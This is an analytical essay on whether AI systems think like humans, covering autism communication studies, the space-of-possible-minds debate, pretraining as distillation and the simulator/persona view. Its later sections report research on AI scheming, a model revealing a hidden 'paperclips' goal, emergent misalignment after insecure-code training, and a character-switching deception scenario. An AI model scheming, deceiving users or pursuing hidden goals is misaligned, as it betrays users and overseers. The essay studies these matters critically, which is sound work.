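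*Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (Crompton, Ropar and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a version of the game of Telephone. The study divided 72 adults into nine chains of eight people. Three chains were entirely autistic, three were entirely non-autistic, and three alternated between autistic and non-autistic people. A researcher told the first person in each chain a story about a bear on a surreal adventure, containing 30 details, and each person retold it to the next. People in the autistic chains passed on an average of 12.96 details and those in the non-autistic chains 12.40, but those in the mixed chains passed on only 8.92.

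This evidence that likeness helps is weaker than it looks. Crompton and colleagues describe the mixed chains as losing details faster, but in their regression the gap between the mixed and non-autistic chains was widest at the beginning and then narrowed. The estimates were about 20 details for the first person and 5 for the eighth in the non-autistic chains, and about 14 and 3 in the mixed chains. The first person in each mixed chain was non-autistic, had heard the story from the researcher, and knew that the next listener was autistic. The researchers suggest that these people may have been anxious or may have simplified the story on purpose, neither of which is a failure to understand. The mixed chains still did somewhat worse after adjusting for their poor start, retaining an average of 52% of the first person's details, compared with 59% and 64% in the other chains. But everyone in a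 chain inherits the losses of those before them, so the experiment provided something closer to nine independent observations than 72.

A much larger follow-up, *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025), did not find the effect. It tested 311 adults in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, using chains of six and both a fictional story and a factual passage. A journal had accepted the researchers' plan before they collected the data, and their analysis allowed for the links between people in the same chain. The three types of chain did not differ significantly in how much they passed on, although the researchers had predicted that the mixed chains would again do worse. The data favoured a model without chain type over one that included it, by a factor of about 8 for the story and 125 for the factual passage. The autistic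 chains lost details of the story slightly faster than the non-autistic ones, but nobody had predicted this difference and it only just reached statistical significance.

*Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment within and between autistic and non-autistic adults* (Wilks, Foster and colleagues, 2025) also found no breakdown in mixed chains. Its 310 participants showed one another how to twist a puzzle toy into the shape of a dog. The experiment ran at the same three sites over much the same period, probably with many of the same people, so it is weaker evidence than a separate replication would be.

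Crompton and colleagues suggest that their new sample varied so much in age, gender and ethnicity that other differences between partners mattered more than autism. Its younger autistic participants may also have tried harder to hide their autism. These explanations are possible, but the larger study was better designed and removes most of the support that the original experiment gave the idea.

However, neither experiment required much human modelling. Retelling a story about a bear takes a good memory and clear speech, but doesn't require guessing what the listener thinks. Crompton and colleagues cite some smaller studies that are more relevant. Non-autistic people have trouble identifying autistic people's facial expressions and mental states. Both autistic and non-autistic observers predict the actions of people in their own group more accurately than those of people in the other group.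 Simulation theory predicts this pattern, but it is also compatible with theory-theory, since people may know more about the kind of person they have spent most time with or attended to most closely. Crompton and colleagues warn that research in this area has so far relied on single, fairly small studies with differing methods.

The idea itself is also disputed. Livingston, Hargitai and Shah (2024) argue in *The double empathy problem* that researchers have defined it poorly and confused it with other concepts. Bollen and van Grunsven reply in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis* that mainstream autism research urgently needs such an alternative. Part of the confusion is over the word "empathy", which the critics use to mean feeling what other people feel in The Conversation's *Do we have more empathy for people who are similar to us?*. A person could share a friend's distress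 without being able to predict what he will do next, and only the prediction counts as human modelling.

### What a mind without the shortcut would have to learn

Having a human-like mind is not enough to model people well, since Stich's students had human minds and still mispredicted how people would treat lottery tickets. It is also not necessary for every prediction, because the simple statistical rules that Bishop and Trout describe have no minds and often predict people better than experts do. A human-like mind can still save a great deal of learning, but how much depends on what one is trying to predict.

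A mind very unlike ours could still use part of this shortcut. If it knows who the third President was, it can use its own answer to predict what a well-informed person will say, and if it reasons validly, it can work out what Sven will conclude about Maria. But it might immediately see many consequences that Sven would never notice and assume he had seen them too, which would be its own version of the egocentric error. To avoid this, it would have to learn where human reasoning usually stops.

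A system that has never wanted anything like catching a plane can't work out from its own desires and feelings that missing one by five minutes feels worse than missing it by thirty. It would have to learn this by observing people, along with what they want, what counts as an insult, and how someone weighs her pride against her job. It would also need to learn what the children in Wimmer's experiments were still learning, such as that people come to know things by seeing them, hearing about them and working them out. Children take about six years to master this, with whatever help evolution has given them.

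An outsider may even have an advantage in predicting people's quirks. Most people don't think of themselves as strongly attached to a ticket they happened to pick, and they rely on that self-image when they predict what others will do. A system without that self-image could learn from the results that people who chose their own ticket wanted $8.67 for it.

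## The argument from the size of the space of possible minds

An AI very unlike us could not predict people well by using its own mind as a model, so it matters how likely that difference is. According to one well-known argument, an AI would very likely be unlike us, because there are enormously many possible kinds of mind and human minds are only a few of them.

The phrase "the space of possible minds" comes from the British philosopher Aaron Sloman, who published a paper on the structure of that space in 1984. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) includes the minds of animals on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone might build. Sloman thought that the possible designs have an intelligible structure, and that this structure limited what evolution could produce. In *Can we design a mind* (Sloman, 2002), he opposed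 people who think that evolved minds are an unintelligible tangle of mechanisms that happen to work.

Yudkowsky emphasized how little of the space of possible minds humans fill. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he tried to separate the features of human thought that any mind would have from those that only humans have. One of his examples is a punch on the nose. A human who is punched hits back, or makes an effort not to. An inexperienced AI might conclude only that it should not stand in that spot next time. A slightly more experienced one might work out that the attacker meant to hit it, and ask him to stop wanting to. To think of hitting back, the AI would have to see that it and the attacker are opponents, as in chess, and that people throw fewer punches when they expect one in return.

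Yudkowsky doubted that such an AI would separate itself from the rest of the world as we do. If a vandal pulled a gigabyte of memory out of the computer that controls a city's traffic, the program could recognise a setback to its traffic modelling. But it would have no particular reason to think the vandal was attacking it rather than the memory or the traffic.

He admitted that a real AI would not start from nothing, since it would have read on the internet, perhaps millions of times, that humans hit back. In a footnote he added that a fairly stupid AI might retrieve "punch back" from human literature, but might just as easily burst into tears and accuse its attacker of not loving it. The AI in the footnote is more like today's language models than the one in the main example.

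Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft of his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, explained why humans should all lie close together in the space of possible minds. If a complicated organ needs ten genes, each inherited independently and carried by half the population, only 1 person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) will have all ten, so the genes will rarely produce a working organ. Complicated machinery can therefore evolve in a sexually reproducing species only if nearly every member has it. AIs have no common gene pool to keep them alike, and Yudkowsky wrote that two AI designs might differ more from each other than you do from a petunia.

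In a June 2008 blog post, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, he drew the space of possible minds as a sphere, with humans as a tiny dot inside it. A region around the dot contains smarter beings whom we would still recognise as people, and a larger region around that contains everything those beings might grow into. The rest of the sphere contains minds-in-general. Processes such as natural selection, which produce complex designs but are not minds, lie outside the sphere.

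### The modest argument

In the same post, Yudkowsky considered only minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or less. There are roughly 2 to the power of a trillion of them. A claim about every such mind therefore has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one mind has some property has that many chances to be true. So anyone who says "AIs will do X" needs to name a feature of the design that would lead to X.

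People seem inclined to think of an AI as humanlike. The 2006 draft describes an experiment in which Barrett and Keil gave people stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth. The participants knew this but still understood the stories in strongly human terms.

The number of possible minds supports the argument less than it seems to, because the chances of an exception are not independent. For example, no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop running. If minds are software, as Yampolskiy assumes in *The Universe of Minds* (2014), that limit applies to all of them, however many there are. Yudkowsky allowed for such cases by claiming only that there is a mind with almost any *logically consistent* property. Arbital also allows for claims about what most minds would be like, and adds that if we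 dislike a property that most designs have, we may be able to find an unusual design without it.

The comparison with a petunia is a weaker part of the case. Yudkowsky supported it with ATP synthase, a molecular machine that has hardly changed in two billion years and that people share with plants and bacteria. Phil Goetz, a commenter who agreed that the space is very large, thought this proved nothing. He replied that every English document contains the word "the", but this does not make *Hamlet* more like an English restaurant menu than an English novel is like a Russian one. A program with no ATP synthase could still resemble a person in behaviour or reasoning far more than a petunia does.

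The modest argument is sound, but it counts equally against the claim that every AI will think like a human and the claim that every AI will be alien.

### The strong argument

A more ambitious argument uses the same map to predict what our own AIs will be like:

1. The space of possible minds is enormous.
2. Human-like minds fill a tiny part of it.
3. Any AI that people build will be somewhere in this space.
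4. So it will probably not be human-like.

The conclusion does not follow from the first three steps. Let *p*(*m*) be the probability that the actual process of building an AI produces a particular mind *m*. Then

P(human-like) = Σ *p*(*m*), added up over all the human-like minds.

If there are *N* possible minds, *h* of them human-like, and building an AI is equally likely to produce any of them, the probability of getting a human-like one is *h*/*N*, which is practically zero. If the process favours human-like minds, that probability can be close to 1 even though *h*/*N* is just as small. The argument therefore needs another premise, that building an AI is something like drawing a mind at random, or at least that it does not favour human-like minds strongly enough to make up for their rarity.

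Readers can easily miss the premise that an AI would be a random pick from the space of possible minds. The AI Alignment Forum's entry on mind design space explains that evolution gave humans their emotions and senses, and concludes that we can't expect "a random alien or AI" to share them. But people don't build AIs at random. One of the first readers of Yudkowsky's 2008 post asked him whether he thought humans could produce every possible AI.

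In his 2006 draft, Yudkowsky pointed out that engineers do not pick designs at random. Nobody can predict whether an arbitrary program will even multiply correctly, but engineers make reliable chips because they choose designs they understand. He feared that AI researchers would instead keep adding algorithms that worked, without understanding the combined system. That is a reason to think the builders will not control what kind of mind they produce, but it does not yet show that the mind will be very different from a human one.

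### A hundred letters

An example with ordinary text shows how much the argument depends on the missing premise. There are 27¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³, possible strings of 100 characters made from the 26 letters and the space. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that each letter of English carries about one bit of information once the reader has seen the preceding text, because the earlier letters make most continuations very unlikely. At one bit per letter, only about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, of the strings look like English.

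Only one string in 10¹¹³ is therefore English-like. A machine that typed a trillion random strings a second for the age of the universe would almost certainly not produce one. Yet a language model trained on English produces one nearly every time, because training has made the rest of the space extremely improbable. Someone who knew only the size of the space would wrongly expect the model to produce gibberish.

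In *Counting Arguments and AI*, the essayist SE Gyges discusses a similar case, a 2024 paper in which Iris van Rooij and her co-authors argue that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable. They illustrate this with a fifteen-minute conversation, which has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations. Gyges replies that almost all of these are nonsense that no sensible algorithm would consider, and that the same reasoning would imply that phone autocorrect could not work.

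Someone who expects alien minds can accept all this and still deny that it shows much about minds. The example restricts only the output, and very different processes can produce the same output. The string "the meeting has moved to four so please bring the figures" could come from a secretary who wants her colleagues to turn up on time, a program that copies old messages out of a file, or a network that calculates the probability of each next letter. Only the secretary cares about the meeting, yet the output of all three falls within the same 10³⁰ strings.

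The example concerns behaviour, one of the four levels of likeness, but the strong argument can still be defended for representations, reasoning and motives. *An anthropomorphic AI dilemma* sets a demanding standard for this internal likeness. To work internally "very much like" a human, an AI would have to share most of whatever produces human-level abilities, much of which nobody yet understands. Getting angry or being slow at arithmetic would be neither necessary nor sufficient.

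This reply protects the strong argument from the example, but the existence of many processes that fit is not enough. It also needs a premise about which ones training tends to produce. In a simple network, for instance, swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of 1,000 units has about 10²⁵⁶⁷ such arrangements, and nobody would call them different ways of thinking. The copying program also stops being a candidate once the text is new and long enough, because no stored file could contain it. Fewer processes of practical size can produce human-like output as the situations become more varied, and nobody knows whether those that remain resemble ours.

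### Engineers start from existing designs

The philosopher Colin Allen raised an early objection in a commentary on Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a chapter in the Springer volume *Singularity Hypotheses*. Allen agreed that engineering, like evolution, explores only a tiny fraction of design space. But he called both processes "historically-bound" because they modify past designs. Engineers have a target, but they also choose an existing platform to start from, then test and refine.

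If Allen is right, the AIs that people build will cluster around earlier machines, and we would have to study those machines to learn what the cluster is like. Allen did not say it would be human-like. He criticized Yudkowsky for skipping ahead to superhuman AI without considering how engineers would get there, and he thought the dangers might differ depending on whether engineers got there by developing self-driving cars or military robots.

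A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 post had already suggested an answer. Evolution gets stuck with old parts such as ATP synthase because so many newer parts depend on them, but a programmer can throw out a part, or the whole program, and start again. This is true up to a point, although developers who have spent years and billions of dollars on one kind of network are reluctant to abandon it.

A better answer for the defender is that this history is mostly a history of machines. Deep Blue's engineers built on earlier chess programs, but that did not make it think more like Kasparov. Allen's objection defeats the idea that an AI would be drawn at random from the space of possible minds, but it gives no reason to expect the AI's mind to be more like ours.

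### A thin region in a large space

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, tried to show that the region is both small and near. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, written in 2023 after Yudkowsky repeated the argument on a podcast, he called the picture of a giant sphere with humans in one corner extremely misleading. Real data with many dimensions almost always lie on thin, twisted surfaces with vast empty gaps between them, rather than filling a sphere. For example, a black-and-white picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is a point in a space of a million dimensions, but nearly every point in that space looks like static, and the pictures people take occupy a tiny part of it.

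Pope thinks that the powerful minds people could build in the near future are confined in the same way, partly because few learning processes work well. Researchers who only wanted a system that was good with language ended up training it with a lot of prediction, followed by a little reinforcement learning. He thinks the brain learns in much the same way, and that evolution and engineering have therefore converged. The supply of data is also limited, and most of it is human text, much of which comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Pope concludes that the resulting minds will differ from one another mainly in their data, and will be more human-like than the similarity of the learning processes alone would suggest.

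As evidence that the region is thin, Pope cites work that joined parts of separately trained networks, and an experiment that trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40 numbers. The second result is striking but does not settle much, because 40 numbers with ten distinguishable settings each still allow 10⁴⁰ classifiers, and an image classifier is very different from a mind. He accepts that ordinary training, which adjusts all the parameters, is much less restrictive.

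A defender of the strong argument can accept that the region is thin but deny that it is close to us. The description "mostly prediction, plus some reward" is loose enough to fit a rat as well as a human. AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without human data, was also a neural network, but it is not usually cited as an example of human-like thought. Pope's claim is also about the near future, whereas Yudkowsky worries most about later AIs, including ones that redesign themselves and might not keep the same methods or data.

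Pope's argument therefore depends mostly on the human text, as does Cannell's claim that pretraining partly distils human minds. Without that text, Pope's argument would still support the view that AIs will resemble one another, but would give only weak support to the view that they will resemble people.

### Counting as evidence

Other critics object to the whole style of reasoning. *Counting arguments in AI safety* sets out its general form: when we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, we should expect Xs unless we have a strong reason to expect Ys. The greater number of Xs therefore supports the prediction only if we have no such reason.

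Gyges compares this argument to one that creationists use against evolution. They calculate the chance that a working protein would assemble itself at random, get a number such as one in 10⁷⁷, and conclude that somebody must have designed it. The calculation leaves out natural selection, which keeps the variants that work and builds on them. The protein that detects green light in our eyes is very hard to get from scratch but fairly easy to get from the one that detects red, since the two are about 96% similar. Gyges thinks AI developers also search outward from what they already have, human data and earlier AI systems, so the size of the whole space is irrelevant.

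In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticize a related argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing its own. According to that argument, a schemer could have almost any goal, while a non-schemer must have benign ones, so there are more possible schemers for training to find. Critics compare this argument with overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples but fails on new ones. A large network can fit its training examples in a vast number of ways, most of which would fail on new examples, but in practice networks often do well on them.

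Defenders have a reasonable reply about overfitting. Researchers worked hard to find methods that avoid it, and by the time they succeeded they had strong reason to expect success. Before that, the count was a fair warning of overfitting. On this view, counting is a fallback for when one knows little about the process, and nobody yet knows enough about how training shapes motives to do without it.

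However, even as a fallback, a count depends on what we count. If a particular mind needs only a billion of the file's trillion bits, and the machine never reads the rest, that mind appears in 2 to the power of 999 billion different files. A mind that needs every bit appears in only one. Counting files therefore gives simple minds overwhelmingly more weight, while counting minds weights them all equally. Gyges makes a related point about Solomonoff induction, which also favours simple hypotheses. Since nobody knows how simple human-like minds are compared with the alternatives, we can't tell from either count what to expect.

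Gyges goes too far in claiming that Yudkowsky's pessimism rests only on counting. Some quotations do support him. In 2013 Yudkowsky warned about a superintelligence with "a randomly generated utility function", meaning randomly chosen preferences, and the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares describes a mature AI's preferences as "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". But *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which is also hostile to the book, reports that the book supports its thesis with an analogy to natural selection. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and produced people who want ice cream. If training is similar, it may produce preferences that nobody intended.

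Pope rejects the analogy, because evolution could shape only our learning process and our built-in rewards, while training adjusts an AI's thinking directly. Whoever is right, this dispute is about what a particular process does, which the strong argument left out. It is also much more about motives than about the other levels. An AI could share our concepts and reason as we do while wanting something no human has ever wanted. It could also be thoroughly human-like and still be hostile, as people often are.

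### A shared world

The remaining objection is that any mind that has to cope with our world will end up with many of our concepts. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls a version of this the natural abstraction hypothesis. A tennis ball contains more than 10²⁴ atoms, but you can predict where it will land from little more than its position and velocity. A human, an alien and a computer that had to make this prediction with little computation would therefore all find it useful to treat the ball as one object. According to the hypothesis, much of the world can be summarised in this way, many kinds of learner will discover roughly the same summaries, and these are largely the concepts that people already use.

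If so, minds that work well in our world vary much less than possible minds in general, at least in their representations. This is close to Sloman's original idea that the space of possible minds has a structure that limits what can arise in it. Later experiments have measured how far the representations of different networks agree.

Defenders of the strong argument can answer that the world does not determine every concept. People divide up colours partly according to the three kinds of colour receptor in their eyes, and an animal with different receptors may divide them differently. Yudkowsky's traffic controller is another example. He expected it to learn eventually to distinguish its own internal processes from the outside world, because the distinction is useful. But he did not expect this distinction to matter more to it than the one between memory and disk space, whereas for humans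 the self is central to social life. A system can also have a concept without the motive that accompanies it in humans, so a controller could know precisely what revenge is without wanting it.

For modelling humans, though, shared concepts may be enough. "She believes he was joking" and "she wants to be taken seriously" may be useful summaries in the same way that a ball's position and velocity are. If so, even a very alien mind would have a reason to discover beliefs and desires if it had to predict people. A system that controls traffic using concepts like "car" and "junction" may never need the concept "insult", but one that has to predict what a colleague will say about her report will need it almost immediately.

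## The argument that AI built by humans inherits human thinking

The inheritance argument has to rest on something that passes from people to their machines, because the number of possible minds doesn't determine which kind people will build. Developers might copy the way people reason, or build networks that learn as brains do. The systems they build also have to work in a human economy, and language models learn mostly from human writing. Each of these could make an AI resemble us in some ways and leave it strange in others.

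### Copying the way people reason

Some of the earliest AI programs were designed to imitate human thought. In the late 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon asked people to solve logic problems while thinking aloud, and designed the General Problem Solver to go through similar steps. The program compared its situation with the goal, picked out a difference and looked for an action that would reduce it. A parent who wants to get a child to nursery school reasons in much the same way: the obstacle is distance, a car would deal with that, and the car needs a new battery. Newell and Simon then compared the program's steps with what their subjects had said.

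An AI of this kind would inherit human reasoning steps directly, but only the ones people can report. The shoppers who preferred the right-hand nightgown denied that its position mattered, so they would have given a programmer the wrong rule for how they chose.

AI research mostly moved away from building in human knowledge. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton drew on 70 years of the field to argue that this approach helps at first but eventually loses to general methods, search and learning, which improve as computers get faster. Chess was one of his examples. Kasparov had told an interviewer in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him, because intelligence included intuition and imagination. Deep Blue, which had neither, beat him in 1997. Yudkowsky and Soares, on the site If Anyone Builds It, compare his mistake to expecting a robotic arm to fail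 without blood, as a human arm would.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) calls AI "grown more than designed", meaning that a model results from repeating a simple optimisation step with an enormous amount of computing power. Very little of the developers' way of thinking gets in through the code. But Sutton's lesson applies to what researchers write into a program by hand, and a general learning method can still pick up human habits if it learns from humans.

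### A similar kind of learner

An AI could also think like a human because both learn by the same method. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell contrasts two theories of the brain. According to evolved modularity, the brain is a collection of specialised mechanisms that evolved separately for tasks such as language, everyday physics and social relations. According to the universal learning hypothesis, which he favours, a single powerful method learns all of these within a lifetime. He thinks this method amounts to approximate Bayesian inference, which means revising the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in, and that evolution and AI researchers both found it. On this view, the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, and a large neural network is another learner of the same kind.

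Cannell supports this by comparing the computation used by brains and neural networks. He estimates that a brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations in 30 years, and says that networks trained with that much computation already capture much of human intelligence, though not all. These totals fit the theory but do little to confirm it, since very different programs can use the same amount of computation. But by his figures, a person takes in around 10 billion tokens in 30 years, at about 10 a second, while GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, may have trained on a thousand times as many. Cannell accepts that GPT-4 knew far more than any one person but seemed to lack much of a human expert's ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

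Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks each theory is right about a different part of the brain. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, a response to Cannell's earlier writings, he treats the cortex and several connected regions as a general learning system. But the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many small mechanisms that the genome specifies individually, such as a cluster of cells that controls behaviour related to hunger. In his view, these regions supply our innate drives, the built-in rewards that guide what the learning system pursues. These mechanisms can be very crude. For instance, humans may have an innate face detector in the brainstem that actually responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle.

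Byrnes and Cannell agree that a full description of these rewards might take thousands of lines of code, but they disagree about how much of human motivation the description would cover. Byrnes believes the drive for social status is innate, while Cannell thinks infants acquire it because they try to control whatever affects them, including their parents' beliefs and the position of their own limbs.

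This dispute bears on whether AI inherits human thinking, because engineers have built something like the learning system but nothing much like the hypothalamus. If Byrnes is right, a network could share our concepts and our way of acquiring them but have none of our motives. If Cannell is right, a machine with a few general drives might also come to care about status, but it would presumably need something like a childhood among people who controlled the things it wanted, which no language model has. The networks are also very different from brains, as Marks and colleagues concede, so a shared learning method is a weak reason to expect even the same representations.

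### Culture and the economy

The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to inherit our culture instead of our genes, and his 1988 book *Mind Children* described future robots as humanity's descendants. The economist Robin Hanson similarly expects AIs to emerge within our economy and inherit much from it, including its languages, tools and institutions. He also thinks our biological descendants may differ greatly from us, in which case strangeness alone would not set AIs apart from them.

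Companies have a commercial reason to build AI that fits in with people, because they will lose customers if an assistant can't follow an ordinary request. But customers pay for what the assistant does and have little reason to care whether it reaches its answers the way they would. So the market rewards human-like behaviour where it is useful, but doesn't require human-like reasoning or motives.

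Human culture may influence an AI's thinking more deeply, because an AI can learn from culture as well as serve it. In a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that humans had pulled ahead of chimpanzees through a major change in how the brain works. He attributed much of the difference to a range of small adaptations and to a culture that accumulates knowledge. He added that AI systems will train in a cultural environment from the beginning.

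However, human culture is full of characters that are not human, so an AI built by humans also inherits our ideas of how inhuman machines behave. Marks and colleagues describe a test in which researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning for it with an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded this goal, and think the model took it from stories about AI. They also cite Tice and others, who added descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining data and got a worse-behaved assistant.

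### Pretraining as distillation

Cannell argues mainly from the training data. Someone who wants to replicate a set of mysterious neural networks, but can't look inside them, can train a new network on a huge collection of their inputs and outputs. This method, called distillation, works surprisingly well. Cannell regards human brains as the mysterious networks and the internet as the collection of examples. He concludes that the width of the space of possible minds is "completely irrelevant", because training moves AI toward a known place in it.

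The comparison between pretraining and distillation leaves out some differences. An engineer who distils one network into another can usually put any question to the original and see the probability it assigns to each possible answer. Pretraining text contains only the words each writer chose, and nobody can ask her what else she might have written. The text also omits much of what writers were responding to, such as the meeting that provoked an angry email. And because it comes from millions of people, most of whom contributed very little, it captures hardly anyone's thinking in full.

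Cannell says his view correctly predicted that language models would have human quirks, such as susceptibility to flattery and difficulty multiplying numbers. But a shared weakness is good evidence of distillation only if it has the same cause in humans and models, and a network may have trouble with long multiplication for different reasons than people do.

### What the training objective rewards

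The mathematics of pretraining makes it clearer how much Cannell's argument can support. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that a piece of human text is *x*, and let *Q*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives it. Over a large amount of text, the average penalty is

−Σ *P*(*x*) log *Q*(*x*) = *H*(*P*) + *D*(*P*‖*Q*).

The first term, *H*(*P*) = −Σ *P*(*x*) log *P*(*x*), is the entropy of human text, the unpredictability that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. Training cannot change it. The second term, *D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log [*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)], is the divergence between the human distribution and the model's. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so training can lower the penalty only by bringing *Q* closer to *P*.

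Suppose that after the words "She answered him", half of all writers continue with "coldly", a quarter with "angrily" and a quarter with "calmly". The entropy of their choices is 1.5 bits. A model that gives "calmly" a probability of one half and the other two words a quarter each has an average penalty of 1.75 bits. The extra 0.25 bits is the divergence, which training would reduce by pushing the model towards the writers' proportions.

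The formula contains *Q* but doesn't specify how the model calculates it, so the training objective supports only Cannell's conclusion about outputs. His conclusion about human-like cognition also depends on the claim that a process very unlike ours could not produce the same outputs with a reasonable amount of computation.

The formula constrains even the model's outputs less than it seems to. Because the penalty is an average, errors in rare situations hardly affect it. If a situation comes up once in a billion tokens, and the model's prediction there is 10 bits worse than it could be, the average rises by a hundred-millionth of a bit. A model could match people almost perfectly in ordinary text and still behave quite differently from them in a situation that hardly anyone has written about.

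### Predicting a person and being one

Yudkowsky drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same objective. He argued that language models are predictors, not imitators, and that predicting people is harder than being one of them. One of his examples is a hash function, which turns a text into a string of characters in a way that nobody can practically reverse. A person can quickly produce a hash followed by its original text by choosing the text, computing the hash and putting the hash first. A model that predicts from left to right is given the hash first, so it can predict the text only by reversing the function.

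Suppose the text is 20 random letters, which carry about 94 bits of information, and the hash is 256 bits long. If the letters came first, a model that could compute the hash would have a total loss of 94 bits, all from the letters. An ideal predictor would have the same total loss if the hash came first, because the order doesn't change how much information the two strings contain together. A predictor that can't break the hash would have a loss of about 350 bits. Writing the hash first takes no extra effort, but matching the ideal predictor in that order would take superhuman ability.

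Yudkowsky is therefore right that the training objective does not limit models to human intelligence. He also argued that, because the task is different from being human and harder, it would be surprising if the models thought as humans do. He compared the model to an actress who knows you well enough to predict and imitate your mistakes, but who need not be as error-prone herself.

This second step is less secure, because what a perfect score requires may have little to do with what a real model learns. Many people want to predict the winning lottery numbers, but none learns how. One critic of Yudkowsky's argument imagined a version of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which may be harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, yet any beginner can win a third of the time. Another critic pointed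 out that a model has limited computing power, so it matters how much computation each prediction takes. If a person keeps making the same kind of mistake, the simplest way to predict it may often be to reproduce the process that causes it.

A further reply was that the models are indeed predictors, but that this leaves open where their ability comes from. A model might do its most useful thinking in order to predict what people say, or by predicting what they say. To test this, one could ask a model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, and then to predict the words of a person reasoning about it step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying the steps people take.

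Models that write out a chain of thought provide mixed evidence for this argument. Pachocki says that much of their capability comes from this written reasoning, which fits the idea that human reasoning steps help models solve problems. But reinforcement learning has also shaped those steps, so we can't attribute the whole gain to copying people. He adds that better pretraining has made models much smarter even when they write nothing out. More of their thinking now happens in a form that need not resemble human writing.

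In his exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky had made a related argument about the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. He argued that you would need all of an AGI's cognitive powers, as well as your own, to pose as one in front of a real AGI. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with abilities at least as broad as ours.) By the same reasoning, a machine would need all of our cognitive powers to pass an unrestricted Turing test. He expected this to happen only after the world had ended.

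It is reasonable to think that an AI impostor would need every human ability, or some substitute for it, to pass an unrestricted test, because a judge with unlimited time could probe any of them. In a restricted test, it needs only the abilities the judge checks, and Yudkowsky accepted that AIs might pass such tests much sooner. In either case, the argument doesn't show that the AI thinks like a human, because an impostor that can do everything a human does might do it through human-like thinking or by modelling humans extremely accurately.

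### What stands behind the persona

If the assistant people talk to is a character, something must be producing it. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators*, a blog post on the work of the pseudonymous writer Janus, explains that Janus called GPT models simulators. Janus thought they were different from the kinds of AI that early alignment theorists had imagined, such as an agent with a built-in goal like stopping global warming.

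A simulator in this sense resembles the laws of physics. The same laws govern a person and a rock, and the person's aims aren't part of those laws. Likewise, a language model can continue the words of a saint or a murderer without having the aims of either. The network itself only assigns probabilities to the next token. A character appears when a program repeatedly picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Janus therefore saw no conflict between calling the models predictors and calling them simulators, since a predictor run repeatedly in this way becomes a simulator.

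Marks and colleagues extend the idea to post-training, which they treat as evidence about who the Assistant is. If training rewards a particular answer to a question, the model becomes more likely to simulate a character who would give that answer. This would explain a surprising result known as emergent misalignment. Betley and others trained a model to write code with security flaws in answer to simple requests, and it began to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world. On this account, the two are linked because a person who quietly sabotages a customer's program is also more likely to be malicious in other ways. When the requests openly asked for insecure code, the broader effect disappeared. Marks and colleagues compare this difference to the one between a child praised for bullying and a child praised for playing a bully in a school play.

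These results suggest that training can shape something like a human character. They don't establish whether anything besides that character also influences the AI's behavior, and Marks and colleagues consider several possibilities.

| View | What is behind the Assistant | Is it enough to understand the Assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | A simulator with no aims of its own | Yes, apart from faults in the simulation |
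| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses between characters | Not always |
| Actor | Another human-like character, who plays the Assistant | Only if the actor is faithful to the part |
| Shoggoth | An alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons | No |

An unfaithful actor might have Hamlet call for higher pay for actors. The shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, could change its part too, but its reasons might make no sense to us. It could also drop the part altogether.

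The router, which chooses between characters, can produce behavior that no character intends. Suppose a model has learned to simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know what happened and Alice never answers those questions, but the system as a whole still deceives the user. The router would not be human-like, even though both characters would be.

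Some of Anthropic's tests count against both extreme views. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting. It wrote no poem and continued the text as if it came from a data file, much as a model would before post-training. If an alien agent with its own goals were in charge, one might expect some sign of it outside the chat, but Marks and colleagues usually see none.

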